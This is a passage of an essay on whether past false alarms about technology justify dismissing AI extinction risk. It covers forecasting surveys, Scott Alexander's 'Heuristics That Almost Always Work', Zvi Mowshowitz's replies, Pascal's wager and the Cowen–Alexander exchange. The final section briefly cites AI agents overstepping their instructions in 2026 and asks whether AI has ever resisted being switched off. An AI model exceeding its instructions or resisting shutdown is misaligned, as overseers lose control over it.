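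*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a much stronger conclusion from similar material. It argues that the fear of AI is only the newest of many panics and that every earlier one was mistaken. Its examples include a 1964 article announcing an age of famine and a pundit's 2019 forecast of how many people the next pandemic would kill. Even if the pundit's number was far too high, a pandemic did begin within months of the forecast.

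### Which past cases count?

AI is a new technology, a product of the computer industry, and the subject of a predicted apocalypse. Each of these categories has its own base rate, and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. The historical record can't solve it, because someone has to choose the category before consulting the record.

Buterin proposed a very different comparison in 2023. He described AI as a new type of mind and grouped it with the few times one form of life overtook another, as when humans surpassed the other apes. Those apes now survive largely where humans let them. The comparison is alarming, but it assumes that AI will behave like a competing species. Evolution shaped apes and humans to compete, and nobody has shown that AI is shaped to compete in the same way.

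The opposite choice also contains an assumption. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. A person can sensibly hold all three views, but saying that people should keep AI under control is not evidence that they will.

Forecasters have come to expect AI to matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that 53 percent of experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", up from 38 percent in the first survey. Among superforecasters, the most common answer had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These forecasts are about AI's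 importance, and a technology could matter more than any other this century and still stay under human control.

People who argue about AI sometimes use the phrase "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which one side compares AI to the printing press and the other compares it to the extinction of the mammoths. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view", the usual name for forecasting from similar cases. He thought people had come to use it for many different methods, including deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds odd, and were giving all of them a good reputation that only some had earned.

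Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from a short record, illustrates how much depends on the choice of comparison. It is not used here to estimate the risk from AI. If something has happened *s* times in *n* comparable cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the forecaster thought every possible rate equally likely before seeing any cases.

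No technology has caused human extinction, so *s* is 0 and the chance is 1/(*n* + 2). With 20 past technologies, that is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. With 200, it is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. The estimate falls ninefold only because the same history is divided more finely, perhaps by counting the telegraph, the telephone and the mobile phone separately. Using only the case of humans and other apes, and counting it as a loss of control for the apes, gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 percent.

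The zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction. Any historian who does this calculation will find zero, however dangerous inventions are. The record could contain accidents that killed a tenth or a half of humanity, though, and it contains none. That is reassuring to the extent that a technology able to kill everyone would probably have caused a smaller disaster first.

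### Forecasters who started from different histories

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave extinction from AI a much lower probability than AI experts did, and neither group persuaded the other. The blogger Scott Alexander, among others, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that explanation in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by giving a smaller group much more time.

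One study recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

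The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and finished at 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics' median chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by then was 90 percent, and the worried group's was 88 percent. They differed over what would follow and how fast. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were close,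 at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises a study in which participants sceptical of AI risk and participants worried about it chose different reference classes. The sceptics rely on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants start from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Each group could understand the other's arguments and still see no reason to give up its own starting point.

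The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary thought this might reflect the groups' positions, since people who expect a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign. That worry is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because the study had only 22 participants, and the worried ones came through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

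Rosenberg and colleagues also defined catastrophe narrowly. The definition covered only human extinction and cases where, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below a million or its economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not have counted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are known. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. One of the four was an AI earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters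 had given a 2.3 percent chance.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The assumption of slow change did well in general but badly on AI, as one would expect if AI were different in kind. But faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show that the worried group is right about extinction, and participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

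The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a larger survey from May and June of that year. It used a different definition, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one on that scale could happen, much as engine fires led to firewalls.

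## What does "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" show about rare catastrophes?

If a full count found that warnings about new technologies had nearly always been false, ignoring them would be a good heuristic, a simple rule that people use instead of examining each case. Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (on his blog Astral Codex Ten, February 2022) describes experts who rely on rules that good, and how this can harm the people who trust them.

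### The guard, the futurist and the queen

Alexander begins with a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly ever attracts robbers. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but Alexander thinks the owners could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. The guard is there for the rare night when a robber does come, and he will ignore that noise too.

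The futurist in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" responds to every technology company's announcement by saying that nothing will change. He predicts that cars will stay on the ground and people will keep paying in dollars. He ends up with the best forecasting record because all his rivals occasionally fall for hype.

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. The only early signs are slight changes in the lava's colour and the sulphur's smell. Some of her experts study these signs honestly, while others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". When an honest expert raises an alarm and nothing happens, the queen punishes him and promotes the confident ones. After five hundred years, all the advisers consult the rock. They keep consulting it as the earth shakes, and then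 the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The guard's story shows that an expert who only repeats a well-known rule adds no information, which is true almost by definition. Alexander uses the queen's story to argue that institutions promote people who never raise an alarm. False alarms are more common than missed disasters, so these people look the most accurate over an ordinary career. He supports this with fables and offers no data.

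Alexander also argues that experts who only apply the rule can make their listeners overconfident. Someone who knows the rule starts out 99.9 percent sure that nothing will happen. Several experts then say they have further evidence that nothing will happen, and the listener becomes 99.999 percent sure, which cuts the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the experts were only applying the same rule, the listener should have stayed at 99.9 percent. When readers asked whether this was just Nassim Taleb's idea of "black swans", rare events with enormous effects, Alexander replied that his point was this predictable overconfidence.

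The essay's closing list of things that are "almost always true" includes "This new invention won't change everything" and "This potential threat won't destroy the world". The second is close to the conclusion of the argument from past panics, though the essay mentions neither AI nor Pessimists Archive. The essay's futurist fits the argument less well, because he dismisses promises as readily as dangers, whereas Andreessen expected AI to transform the world.

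The essay's warning about double counting is the part that applies best to the AI debate. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun all pointed to the same collection of cuttings, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in the cuttings themselves. Superforecasters' low estimates may also rest partly on the rule that nothing changes, though the sceptics who studied the arguments for weeks were plainly doing more than applying that rule. Agreement among the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction also counts for less to the extent that they learned their fears from one another.

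### What an honest expert is worth

A rule that works very well in any single year can still be a poor one to follow for centuries. Forecasting "no eruption" for the queen's volcano is right in 99.9 percent of years, but the chance of at least one eruption within 500 years is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.

How often people apply the rule matters too. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, a former lifeguard who had checked the water every 15 to 30 seconds estimated that somebody was drowning on roughly 1 in 100,000 checks. Assuming every time that nobody was drowning would have been right 99.999 percent of the time, and at least one child would have died.

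Alexander doesn't put figures on the volcano's warning signs. Suppose that honest experts see a certain sign in 90 percent of eruption years and in 1 percent of quiet years. Over 100,000 years, the results would on average be these:

| | Eruption years | Quiet years | Chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| No sign seen | 10 | 98,901 | 0.01% |

Eleven alarms in twelve are false, but the sign that triggers them raises the chance of an eruption about eighty-fold, from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. A queen who looked only at the record of false alarms would miss this and conclude that her experts were hysterical.

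The experts' silence is also informative, since it lowers the risk to about 1 in 10,000. The rock's inscription is the same every year, so it leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000. If two honest experts had really watched for two independent signs of this quality and neither had seen anything, the confidence that Alexander criticises would be justified, because the queen could be almost exactly 99.999 percent sure.

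The same figures show why an expert who copies the rock could win the promotions. An expert who forecasts an eruption whenever the sign appears will be wrong in about 1 percent of years, while the rock will be wrong in only 0.1 percent. Over a thirty-year career, the expert who relies on the sign has about a 26 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm, while the one who copies the rock has a 3 percent chance of missing an eruption. Counting mistakes therefore favours the rock, which misses every eruption, over an expert who predicts nine in ten. Real institutions may not judge experts so crudely.

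### When does a precaution pay?

A precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss that the precaution would avoid, and *C* is what the precaution costs. Say that evacuating the island costs $1 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million if the volcano erupted. In an ordinary year, the expected saving is $100,000, so people should stay at home. After the sign appears it is about $8.3 million, and they should leave, even though eleven evacuations in twelve will turn out to have been unnecessary.

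Only the loss that a precaution could prevent counts in deciding whether to take it. If the island has no boats, a perfect forecast saves nobody. The economist Tyler Cowen argued along these lines in The Free Press in March 2026, writing that it was tempting for the US government to slow AI down but that the country's enemies wouldn't do the same. If he is right, an American pause on its own would prevent little of the loss. That is an objection to one precaution, and it doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

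False alarms can kill people. A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that evacuating a nursing home before a hurricane will almost surely kill some residents who would have survived had they stayed. After a few such false alarms, it is quite rational for officials to want a heuristic that always predicts no disaster.

### "Rock is Strong"

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, defended most of Alexander's characters. The pillow shop's guard is there to deter robbers and satisfy the insurers, which a rock can't do. Alexander also describes a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz worked out that she would see about 160,000 patients. If she missed three cancers, one of them untreatable, finding each of the other two would have meant investigating 80,000 people, with needless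 tests and treatment.

Alexander also doubted that real-life rules are anywhere near 99.9 percent accurate. Countries do fall into dictatorship, and cryptocurrency did become important. He expected the futurist's score to collapse as soon as something the futurist had given almost no chance came true. Whether it would depends on the scoring method. The Brier score, which Alexander mentions, averages the squared errors, so lower is better. Over a thousand questions with one surprise, a forecaster who always says 0 percent scores 0.001, and one who correctly says 0.1 percent scores 0.000999, so the futurist would lose very little. But a logarithmic score would penalise him infinitely for giving a 0 percent chance to something that then happened.

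Mowshowitz's general doubt is still a good one, and it matters for the archive. If 97 percent of alarms about technology were false, ignoring them would still nearly always work, but it would fail thirty times as often as a rule that was right 99.9 percent of the time.

Some rules also take skill to apply. "Your perpetual motion machine doesn't work" is completely reliable because physics forbids such machines, whereas "Ridiculous-sounding ideas are wrong" is much harder to use because somebody has to decide what counts as ridiculous. Alexander's sceptic was right to condemn hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment, but she condemned fluvoxamine just as fiercely and was wrong. People who cite the archive face the same difficulty with AI.

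Mowshowitz defends the weatherman most strongly. In Alexander's fable, a weatherman in a port town never predicts a hurricane, becomes rich and admired, and is wrong once, when a hurricane kills many people. Mowshowitz noted that the town prospered because ships kept sailing while other forecasters were raising alarms. If their warnings meant only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, ignoring them was sensible, but if they meant 20 percent, the weatherman should have been fired. Under the precaution rule, a 2 percent warning justifies action only when the avoidable loss is more than fifty times the cost of acting, and a 20 percent warning only when it is more than five times. Poor warnings can be worse than none if people feel obliged to act on them. Mowshowitz imagined a shaman who throws bones to predict storms, and cited the real case of a single shoe bomber, after whom airline passengers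 had to take off their shoes for a decade.

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work" makes an exception for existential risks. If the hurricane stands for an unsafe artificial general intelligence or an engineered plague that kills everyone, the essay says, "the calculation looks very different". The loss would be so large that even a warning of a 2 percent chance could justify expensive precautions. But this doesn't justify acting on warnings that carry no information, and the shaman's bones are no better at predicting extinction than at predicting storms.

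Mowshowitz blamed the queen for her fate more than the experts, because she had rewarded them for reassuring her. He suggested that she have others judge whether each alarm had been reasonable, and that she become suspicious if too many years passed without one. She might also occasionally have someone dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano to see who reported it.

### Warnings that come too early

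A run of false alarms makes people stop listening, a problem Alexander returned to in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor will look foolish every time until a dose causes harm. Alexander thought people who warn about AI are in a similar position as the systems become more powerful.

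A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the example works only if the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. The objection is largely right, since a doctor who objected to rising doses of a harmless drug would have the same record. But "we don't know if it's safe" was true at 100 mg, even though the patient survived. Each safe dose is some evidence that a slightly larger one is safe, but much weaker evidence that a dose ten times as large is safe.

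### Is this Pascal's wager?

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake, however unlikely the reward. The precaution rule looks open to the same abuse, because anyone who makes *L* large enough can use even a tiny chance of disaster to justify any expense.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made the objection with a parody. A fleet of Vogon warships, the alien demolition crew from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way to destroy the Earth, and rapid AI development might be humanity's only hope. Since there is no evidence against this, the commenter asks, "Are you willing to take that chance?" This invented disaster is a reason to speed up AI, but anyone can invent another that is a reason to stop it. With no evidence for either, the rule gives no reason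 to prefer one policy to the other.

The volcano differs from the Vogons because its warning sign appears ninety times as often in eruption years as in quiet ones. Nobody has observed any such sign of the Vogons. The commenter said predictions of superintelligent AI were equally baseless. Alexander's essay contains no answer to that, so a reply has to come from evidence about AI itself.

People worried about AI give probabilities of catastrophe far larger than the tiny ones in Pascalian arguments. A list by Alexander on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) ran from 2 percent, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90 percent, from Yudkowsky, with the median machine-learning researcher in one survey at 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and they could all be far too high. But even if the lowest were a hundred times too high, the risk would be 1 in 5,000, or an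 expected loss of 1.6 million lives in a population of eight billion, and governments spend money on smaller risks than that.

Some critics reject the probabilities themselves. Doctorow (2026), in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, wrote that worrying about what to do if AI becomes intelligent is "at best a distraction", because he doesn't expect current statistical techniques to lead to intelligence. That is a claim about how AI works, so Alexander's complaint about rocks doesn't apply to it.

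### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen (2023) gave a more ambitious argument for calm in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first posted on his blog in March 2023. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had any real idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

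Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what to expect from it.

He considered several ways to make Cowen's argument work. Cowen might be relying on a very low base rate of inventions killing everyone, but then he would have to explain why inventions are the right comparison. He might be treating extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and so giving it a 1 percent chance. But people can list as many harmless outcomes as they like, and thinking of another reason for the aliens' visit doesn't make them safer. Or he might be counting a danger as zero until someone proves it, as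 some doctors did with human-to-human spread of the coronavirus in early 2020.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He wrote that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then give 50 percent each to extinction, utopia and no great change, which adds up to 150 percent, so we can't get a probability for either side from ignorance alone. Alexander reached his own figure for extinction, 33 percent, by thinking about the case. As a reader of Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen remarked, radical uncertainty ought to temper both optimism and pessimism.

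Alexander was also not entirely fair to Cowen, whose case for going ahead didn't rest on uncertainty alone. Cowen wrote that the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so standing still was not an option. He thought AI could help with other existential risks, and he feared that waiting would let China take the lead. He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. In terms of the precaution rule, he was arguing that a halt would sacrifice a great deal and prevent little harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that Cowen answered, that Alexander replied again, and that they disagreed partly over whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen.

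Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, accepted agnosticism about ordinary technology and about AI in the short term. He rejected it for AI beyond certain levels of capability because he believed most outcomes would then be disastrous, whatever the details. If so, some disaster could be probable even if each specific one were unlikely. That reasoning is fair, but the belief that most outcomes are bad needs its own support. In a later dispute over regulation, he responded to the argument from uncertainty in *AI #132 Part 2*. He replied that uncertainty was a reason to avoid detailed rules about particular uses of AI, and that the uncertainty of the whole enterprise was what people worried about AI wanted to guard against.

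Cowen has since asked people worried about AI for a formal model in place of verbal arguments, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023). By September 2026, according to Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias answered that the investment advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off well. Such bets can test what people expect of AI's progress, but they are little use for testing a forecast of extinction because no one would survive to collect the winnings.

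### Looking at the volcano

People can argue against the danger from evidence, without relying on a rule that always predicts no catastrophe. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) pointed out that computers had become vastly better at humanlike tasks without once resisting being switched off, and that Microsoft had reined in its unruly Bing chatbot with little trouble. The blogger looked for a specific sign of danger and reported that it wasn't there. An argument like that can lose force when the evidence changes, as this one did when agents overstepped their instructions in 2026, or regain it if such incidents stop.

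Alexander's essay shows that a record of false alarms can't by itself rule out a real danger, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to argue in this way. But the essay can't show that AI is the exception. Someone could have made the same argument in 2008 to the physicists about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, and they could have correctly answered that they had already checked whether it was safe.
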